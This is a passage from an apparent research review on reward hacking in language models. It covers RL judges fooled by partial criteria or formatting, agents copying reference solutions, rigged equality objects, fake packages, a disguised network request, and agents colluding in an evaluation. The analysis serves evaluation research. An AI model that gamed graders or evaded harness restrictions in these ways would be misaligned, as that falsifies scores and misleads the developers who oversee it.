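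An exploitation rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the reward is false, or that the model is worse than when training began. The panel's reward for the medical model rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by the middle of the run and was still 0.360 at step 450. Most of the genuine improvement came early. The exploitation rate could also rise because the model runs out of criteria it can learn to genuinely meet, which leaves judge errors as a larger share of the new credits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel's reward also fell late in training.

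HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives a check from outside the training data. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The model trained under GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. The model trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450.

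Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 also grade its answers to the harder HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then every science answer was hitting the length limit, so cut-off answers may account for some of the drop.

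### How good is the panel?

The reliability of the exploitation rate depends on how accurately the panel grades. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on 100 medical and 100 science questions, with about 3,200 graded criteria in each subject. They scored each grader out of 100 using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

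In the comparison with experts, GPT-OSS-120B was about as good as the panel, and GPT-4o-mini was only a few points behind. The gap between the two training judges looks larger when they are measured against the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a criterion counts only if the whole panel rejects it, but this depends on the panel's three models not sharing the same mistakes. The expert comparison, though, used ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, and GPT-4o-mini may do worse on answers from a model that has trained against it.

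Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run, so the results do not show how much the rates would vary between runs. The models were small by current standards, and a frontier model might exploit a judge in ways these could not.

### Three errors that recur

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong. The errors fell into three groups.

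In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. The balance-exercise criterion in the example is open to this error, since an answer might say why the exercises help but not how often to do them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion also required. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a merely related idea or an answer that was just on the right general topic.

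GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind of error made up nearly the same proportion of the total for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A sample of errors from an early checkpoint should therefore show a reviewer most of the kinds that will appear later. The reviewer can also fix some criteria before training continues, for example by splitting a two-part criterion so that the judge can't give full credit for half of it. But the number of errors can still grow, so the reviewer has to count them again at later checkpoints.

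Telling the judge to be strict is not enough. The grading prompt already included an instruction to withhold credit unless the answer met every part of a criterion.

The mix of errors may also look steadier than it was, because GPT-5.4 was told to describe only the logical structure of each error and leave out the subject matter. If the model being trained had learned a trick that worked only on questions about drug doses, for example, that trick would probably have ended up under one of the same three headings.

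Nearly all the judge's errors favour the model. At step 600 of Yang and colleagues' main medical run, the two judges disagreed on 44% of all the criteria they graded. GPT-4o-mini alone gave credit on 41.5% of the criteria, and the stronger judge alone gave credit on 2.5%. A reviewer looking for judge errors in a run like this should start with the credited criteria.

### A judge that formatting could fool

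A judge can also go wrong without a complicated rubric to misread. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. Only one run behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference answers. GPT-4o's prompt was long, with worked examples and rules for unusual cases.

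Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. Su examined a fixed sample of 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of these correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. (Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.) The model had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections called "Key context", many of them made up.

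Asking the judge again did not help, because it gave almost the same score in each of five repeats, with a mean of 33.1%. Searching for the reference answer was far more useful and required few resources.

Su also asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that the judge favours formatting, but Su reports no check that the rewriting kept the facts the same. A stronger rewriting model raised the score to 20.0%, which could mean that the rewriting added some correct facts.

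Su replaced the long prompt with a five-line one that only asked whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference answer. Many later runs showed no reward hacking. The simpler prompt is plausibly harder to exploit, but Su did not compare the two in a controlled test, and the new judge also used a different sampling temperature. Only one of the 16 earlier runs had exploited the old prompt. At that rate, another 16 runs would all be clean about 36% of the time, and it would take 47 runs for that chance to fall below 5%. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were.

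The timing of an exploit is also hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, each with a reward bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and never did in the other two. It tended to start sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers early in training. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have missed two of the six exploits.

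### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Better judging cannot fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

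These percentages don't quite match the table of counts in the paper, perhaps because of how the paper handled ties. The table covers 432 questions on which both comparisons had a winner. The trained model won 373 of them (86%) with the rubric, and the original won 355 (82%) without it. On 304 questions (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The judges working without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

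| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. Criteria that did so carried about 90% of the weight, and criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried about 9%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should include but hard to list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers. The share of penalty criteria that they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

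Longer answers also contained more false claims. But when Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different checkpoints, the answers that met more of the content criteria contained more claims overall but not a higher proportion of false ones.

That matters because the judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and give the lowest mark for factual correctness to any answer with five or more, however long it was. They were also told to mark down padding and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they make the judges' preference for the shorter answers less surprising.

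The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where about 22% of the rubric weight penalizes errors or unwanted content. The trained model won with the rubric but lost without it on 33% of the questions where both comparisons had a winner, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but the model also lengthened its HealthBench answers much less.

### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about incomplete rubrics is correlational. Later experiments changed the reward to see what would happen.

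Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same 7-billion-parameter model, medical dataset and instructions for judging without a rubric. A model trained on the standard rubric reward beat the original in only 10.6% of comparisons. When the reward also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, the figure rose to 68.0%. This is good evidence that what the reward leaves out causes much of the decline. The second figure probably overstates the improvement, though, because the new reward favours nearly the same qualities that the judges were told to look for.

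In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate group of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The separate criteria cover, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

The researchers blame adding up points, which lets a model that misses the urgent decision make up the lost points with easy advice. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming one more item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Training with these groups recovered about a third of the loss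 on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

The two explanations are compatible. How the points are added seems to matter, but most of the loss remained after regrouping, so missing criteria could still account for some of it. Length alone looks like a poor explanation, even though longer answers were the most visible change.

Training on a rubric does not always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a preference from a single judge is weak evidence. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on science with the stronger training judge, it won 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric, but GPT-5.4 appears to have been the only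 judge of those comparisons.

### A warning signal without a judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write each answer with and without the rubric in the prompt. For one answer, the gap is

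gap = [ log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric) ] / number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. They average this over all the answers. The average is normally negative, because the answers came from the prompt with the rubric. As it gets closer to zero, the model given only the question is behaving more like the model that can see the rubric.

This makes sense as a target because the untrained model could already follow a rubric when it saw one. Its medical answers got a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. Under GPT-4o-mini, no checkpoint got above 0.38 without seeing the rubric, so training closed only part of the gap.

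In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise early and then flatten will often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap then stalled or reversed while the judge's reward kept rising, which a developer could have taken as a sign to stop training. Stopping then would have helped only slightly in these runs. In the medical runs with the three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the judge's reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's reward, while choosing it by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

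The signal does not help when the rubric is incomplete, because it measures how closely the model's answers match the rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A developer relying on the signal would have kept training the model towards the longer answers that those judges marked down.

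## Do newer models exploit evaluations more often than older ones?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same training run, so little changed between them except the amount of training. Comparing a released model with its successor is harder because the two differ in abilities and training, and evaluators may have run them in different harnesses. On some benchmarks, exploitation became far more common over several releases and then fell sharply in the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear how much of either change came from the models themselves.

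A model exploits an evaluation only if it has access to a flaw (opportunity), can use it (ability), and tries to (inclination). An exploitation rate depends on all three and doesn't separate them. For example, a rate of 30% could come from a model that always looks for the answer but can reach one on only 30% of tasks, or from a model that can reach an answer on every task but looks for it on only 30% of them.

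### Rates on SWE-Bench Pro

The largest comparison is in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,810 passing transcripts from 29 groups, each containing one model's attempts at one benchmark. LLM judges read each transcript and recorded a violation only if they found direct evidence that the model had knowingly used a hole in the evaluation and that this bore on its grade. The table gives the results for the original version of SWE-Bench Pro.

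| Model | Attempts per task | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The first three models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. The two companies' models attempted different tasks in different harnesses, so the table supports comparisons only between models from the same company.

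All the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The company benefits if people accept the paper's conclusion that benchmarks need continual maintenance. However, the worst results in the paper concern Scale AI's own benchmark.

The matched tasks are those that every model being compared passed. Opus 4.7 passed 66 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5 passed 52, but both passed only 49 of the same tasks. Without matching, a difference in rates might only reflect which tasks each model passed. The rows for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each cover the matched tasks that that model also passed.

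Matching makes the rise larger, though. It leaves out the 17 tasks that Opus 4.7 passed and Fable 5 did not, and Opus 4.7 had violations on 10 of them. As a share of all 70 tasks attempted, violations still rise from 31% for Opus 4.7 to 56% for Fable 5, then fall to 6% for Fable 5.1.

The number of attempts has the opposite effect, making the older model, Opus 4.7, look worse. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation. If those attempts were independent and all passed, a violation rate of about 9% per attempt would produce its 24% rate per task. Attempts at the same task are probably not independent, so the true rate per attempt should lie between 9% and 24%.

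Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both had violations on the same 11 tasks. Fable 5 alone had violations on 25 others, and Opus 4.7 alone had one on 1 other. In the GPT pair, the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, alone had violations on 70 tasks, the older GPT-5.1 alone had one on 1 task, and both had violations on 1 task. If the two models in a pair were equally prone to violations, a split of 25 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

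Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models exploit new holes as well as exploiting old ones more reliably. That is true if each task counts as a separate hole, but most of the new violations seem to be of the same kind, repeated on many more tasks. Across all five benchmarks in the study, the judges assigned GPT-5.6 Sol's violations 84 times to a single category, unauthorized use of reference solutions and hidden test information.

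GPT-5.1's 2% also understates how many of its passes were unearned. The judges called another 29 of its 104 passes unearned without finding enough evidence of deliberate exploitation, for example because the tests had accepted incomplete work. If every unearned pass is counted, the rates for the OpenAI models go from 30% to 70% and then to 4%. The rate of unearned passes therefore slightly more than doubled at first, while confirmed violations rose from 2 to 71.

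### The fall in the newest models

A model that stops copying answers may fail the task, which removes that task from its passes and makes its violation rate harder to compare. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 matched tasks, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those. Luo and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed and got 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. This selection effect therefore explains only about 7 points of the fall. It explains even less for OpenAI, where violations fell by 71 and passes by only 8.

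Even so, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, meaning a closer match between what the models try to do and what people want. They used transcripts from existing runs and did not ensure that every run had the same access to project histories and the network. Most of the fall was in cases involving reference solutions and hidden test information, which dropped from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between the two GPT models. A harness that blocked access to the histories would have produced much the same pattern even if the models were just as inclined to exploit the evaluations.

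The sample of tasks may also have been unusual. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks in the OpenAI comparison. When Deng and colleagues introduced SWE-Bench Pro, the best model solved less than half of the public set. Luo and colleagues describe the sample as stratified, but the two perfect scores suggest it favoured tasks the older models had already passed. If so, a new model would probably do worse on the sample even if it were just as capable.

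The rate depends heavily on the tasks. Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the matched SWE-Bench Pro tasks but on none of the 295 matched tasks from MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. SWE-Bench Pro accounted for 125 of the 170 violations in all the matched comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 had violations on 1 of 78 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 78, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 68. Anthropic's models had too few violations there to show a trend, with no more than three each.

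### Blocking access to the answers

An evaluator can isolate the effect of access to the answers by running the same model with and without it. Jain did this with Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An LLM auditor that did not know which attempts had passed found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Jain then removed the project histories and blocked the network except for approved package registries, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

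A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, of which about 400 would have used a retrieved fix. Blocking access removed only about 100 passes net, so the model apparently still passed roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had been copying. Some of these passes may have used answers from the package registries, which remained open.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from repairing the benchmark. An unnamed frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%). The model often copied answers it could have produced itself, which is evidence that it was inclined to copy even when it didn't need to. A violation rate of 70% therefore does not imply that the score would fall by 70% in a sealed harness.

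Some of the lost passes may be false failures rather than signs of a lack of ability, because the tests enforce requirements that the task description never mentions, which a copied solution meets but an original one can miss.

Dan and colleagues also briefly describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's separate repair of the benchmark. Its developers blocked sites that host code, hid leftover test material and revised 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs should produce changes in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 186.

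Jain tested several models in the same two harnesses, so his results are better than Luo and colleagues' for comparing generations. On SWE-bench Multilingual at the highest effort setting, sealing the harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. Since every model had the same opportunities, the larger drops for newer models must come from differences in their ability or inclination to copy answers, or in how much their scores depended on copying. The results don't show which. For example, Opus 4.6 might have copied often but lost little because it could solve the same tasks without copying.

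OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern. At their highest settings, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. This is evidence that not every new model exploits evaluations more than the one before. It is still consistent with the rise Luo and colleagues found between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Jain did not test GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same model can also lose more points at higher effort. Opus 4.8 lost 4.0 points at medium effort and 9.1 at maximum. Jain also notes that the model attempted more hacks when told to keep working without stopping. A difference between two generations could therefore come partly from the settings evaluators chose.

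Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It develops its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and its own benchmark built from private code, which Jain recommends as less exposed to this problem. But he also reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which is unflattering to Cursor.

### Did the models' inclination change?

A test with open network access gives some evidence that restricted harnesses were not the only cause of the recent fall. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.8, on the 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. In Jain's audit, Opus 4.8 looked up the fix online in 57% of attempts.

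The comparison is loose because the tasks, instructions and counting methods differed. Dan and colleagues had also removed the later project history from their copies. Still, Opus 5 could reach the network and was presumably no worse at searching it than Opus 4.8, so the two models probably differed in how inclined they were to search.

Opus 5 may also have had less need to look anything up. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, while Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. If a model searches for an existing fix when it gets stuck, it will search less as it gets better at programming, even if it is just as likely to copy when stuck. Separating these explanations would require testing the newest models on tasks they usually fail, with an answer accessible.

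Four people worked on both this repair and Luo and colleagues' study, and most of the repair team is at Scale AI, so the two papers are not independent. The rest are at Reflection AI, which develops its own models.

The repaired benchmark can still be exploited. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the graders for 23 of 100 sampled tasks accept a wrong solution that the auditors had confirmed as a hack. One was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The audit doesn't measure how often models submit such solutions, but it does mean that a low exploitation rate on the repaired version could not be explained by a lack of exploitable flaws.

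### What o3 did in 2025

The earlier evidence on whether newer models exploit evaluations more often was mostly an impression. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 was reward hacking on METR's tasks. METR wrote that o3 seemed to do this substantially more often than earlier models, but that it had not measured the overall frequency across models.

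o3's rate of reward hacking differed greatly between two sets of tasks. It was 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. Luo and colleagues give the RE-Bench rate as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run.

METR suggests that o3 found the RE-Bench grader easier to exploit because it could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness. METR also looked for hacking differently on the two benchmarks. For HCAST, it had another model flag suspicious transcripts and then checked them by hand. For RE-Bench, its staff looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking, so they may have caught a larger share of the cases there. METR also counted failed attempts,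 whereas Luo and colleagues counted only passes, so o3's 30.4% and Fable 5's 73% are not directly comparable.

METR's most useful evidence on models' inclination to hack comes from an experiment with instructions. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt for a task on which o3 often hacked, and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and a majority of runs still contained a plan to hack. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of the 20 runs contained such a plan.

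Ability and opportunity were the same in all these runs, so the experiment isolates the instruction's effect on o3's tendency to hack. Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for the hacking, since o3 answered no all ten times it was asked whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention. A similar instruction reduced the behaviour in a different model at Poolside, so o3's lack of response to instructions may not be typical.

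### New kinds of exploit

The rise on SWE-Bench Pro mostly involved a known flaw, but newer models have also exploited evaluations in ways that evaluators had not seen before. In 2024, researchers built a method for generating Python puzzles, each with a function that checks the answer. They later made a harder set and tested about 80 openly available models on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes returned an object rigged to test as equal to whatever the function compared it with, or altered parts of the Python language that the check relied on. The researchers had never seen this in their 2024 experiments.

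Every model got the same 250 puzzles and the same prompt, so differences between the models cannot come from some having more opportunity to hack. Most models rarely hacked, including some that were good at programming. Nearly all the models that hacked often were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Programming skill alone was therefore not enough to make a model hack often, though reasoning might increase both the ability to find an exploit and the inclination to use it. The comparison with 2024 is weaker than the one between the 80 models, because the new puzzles were harder and a few were impossible to solve honestly.

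In one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, a model writes a program to compete against others in a simulated game. Luo and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol reading the simulator's code and discovering that the simulator's random numbers depended on the contents of the competing programs. The model tried 32 versions of its program that differed only in a value with no function, then kept a lucky one. In the results they quote, wins against one opponent ranged from 23 to 40 in 100 games. Here the model itself selected for lucky noise, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

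As at Poolside, closing one route led models to try others. After Dan and colleagues blocked the network, some models could not download software packages their solutions needed. In a few cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling made fake packages or altered stored copies. These attempts passed when the grader ran in the environment the model had been using, but failed in a fresh one because the packages were not part of the submitted solution. Gemini also disguised a request for a package as traffic to the one address it could still reach, but the harness blocked it. Dan and colleagues did not test older models for this behaviour, so it is unclear whether the newer ones were more capable of it or just the first to face these restrictions.

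Automatic detection can miss unintended solutions at first. Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require difficult web searches. In the best single-agent run, an improved detection system flagged three unintended solutions that the original system had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, the new system flagged 11. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

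The corrections barely changed the headline scores, but they show how the choice of remedy affects the result. Marking a flagged answer wrong assumes the model could not have found it legitimately, which was false for most of the 11 flagged answers. Running the question again tests that assumption, although it also gives the model another chance to get lucky.

Exploitation can extend beyond one model's attempt at one task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

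## Do stronger models also reveal correct work being marked wrong?

A grader that rejects correct work underrates a model, the opposite of the error that exploits cause. Designers often discover this problem only once models are good enough to do the work.

A weak model's solution to a task with a faulty test is usually wrong anyway, so the test rarely has a correct solution to reject. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the tests for 80 of them reject every correct solution, and those 80 are as hard as the rest. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

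| Tasks the model does correctly | Score | Recorded failures | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 416 | 16 (4%) |
| 50% | 42% | 290 | 40 (14%) |
| 80% | 67% | 164 | 64 (39%) |
| 95% | 80% | 101 | 76 (75%) |

Ten failures sampled from the weakest model have about a two-thirds chance of including no false failures, while most of ten sampled from the strongest model will be false failures.

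Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured a similar effect on ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation pictures other researchers have relabelled. About 11% of the original labels are wrong. Among the pictures that one older classifier got wrong, the figure is 28%, and among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, it is 61%. Guo writes the share of wrong labels among the failures as

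θ = πc/f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that every classifier fails, and f the share of all pictures that every classifier fails. Here f is 3.8%, so c must be about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled pictures defeated every classifier.

Correct answers are more likely to be marked wrong when a harder benchmark is built by keeping what current models fail. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Having people review the failures can avoid this problem. ImageNet-A also kept failures, but people then picked out the clear pictures, and Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

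### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers independently checked each task for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague, and tests that could fail because of the computer's setup. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

A year later, the set still seemed to have fairly few errors. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. If the other unsolved tasks were invalid at the same rate, the benchmark's error rate would be about 6%, or 10% if that rate also held for tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

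In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

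The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced a detail of the original fix. In one task, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't specify. One such task came from a change that fixed three separate bugs. Models often fixed only the bug in the description and failed because the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

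59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. If no model could honestly pass those 82 tasks, the highest score a model could honestly get would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The best model failed about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of them could have been faulty. The number was probably lower, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

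The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. o3 reliably solved the other 362, so their tests accept at least one kind of solution. Applying the rate to all 500 would imply about 297 faulty tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 80.9%. The 362 may still have faults, such as tests that reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

OpenAI's minimum is well above Brand and Denain's highest estimate. A looser standard is unlikely to explain the gap, because Brand and Denain say they deliberately counted even doubtful cases as invalid. They were reassured partly because each project's maintainers had accepted the original fix. That is good evidence that the fix worked, but not that the tests written for it would pass a different correct fix. Having more reviewers per task probably also helped OpenAI find more invalid tasks. OpenAI competes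 on this benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, but it was also finding fault with its own earlier work.

### Passing a test that should be impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new parameter the description did not explicitly call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a parameter with that name had been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2 and decided to include it because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

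This pointed to contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's problems or answers during training. If honest work has almost no chance of passing a test, a pass is strong evidence that the model had other information. That information could also come from a leak in the harness, such as the project histories, and the reviewers may sometimes have wrongly judged a task impossible. In the Django case, though, the model's reasoning makes memory the most likely source.

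OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and tests, and adjusted its approach based on the model's answers. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. For the clearest cases, a separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were contaminated, so the effect on overall scores is unknown, though the 31 tasks alone are worth 6.2 points.

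The same faulty test can therefore fail a model that solves the task correctly and pass one that has memorized the original fix. When most of the unsolved tasks have such tests, a small rise in the score may reflect more memorization instead of better programming.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a substitute, but in July 2026 it audited that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

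Two reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis but could then use it, so their final labels were not fully independent of it. The two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases on what kind of fault a task had. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

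One task asks for a program that writes entries in a table of contents. The instructions specify the exact spacing and give examples that start with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail. Someone reading the task could easily miss the extra space, but it would stand out if a series of attempts all failed at the same point.

Most of the difference between the two counts seems to come from tests that check too little and so pass incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Without these tasks, the engineers' count is roughly 180 and the agents' is roughly 170, so they found nearly the same number of tasks with other faults, which mostly cause correct work to be marked wrong.

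A model can still pass a "broken" task. The best model scored 80.3%, failing about 144 tasks, so by the engineers' count it passed at least 105 broken ones. At most 69 of those had weak tests, so at least 36 had some other fault. Some of these passes may have come from copied reference solutions.

### Wrong answers in maths and multiple-choice benchmarks

Programming tests can reject one correct solution and accept another. But if a maths problem has a single answer and the reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every correct attempt.

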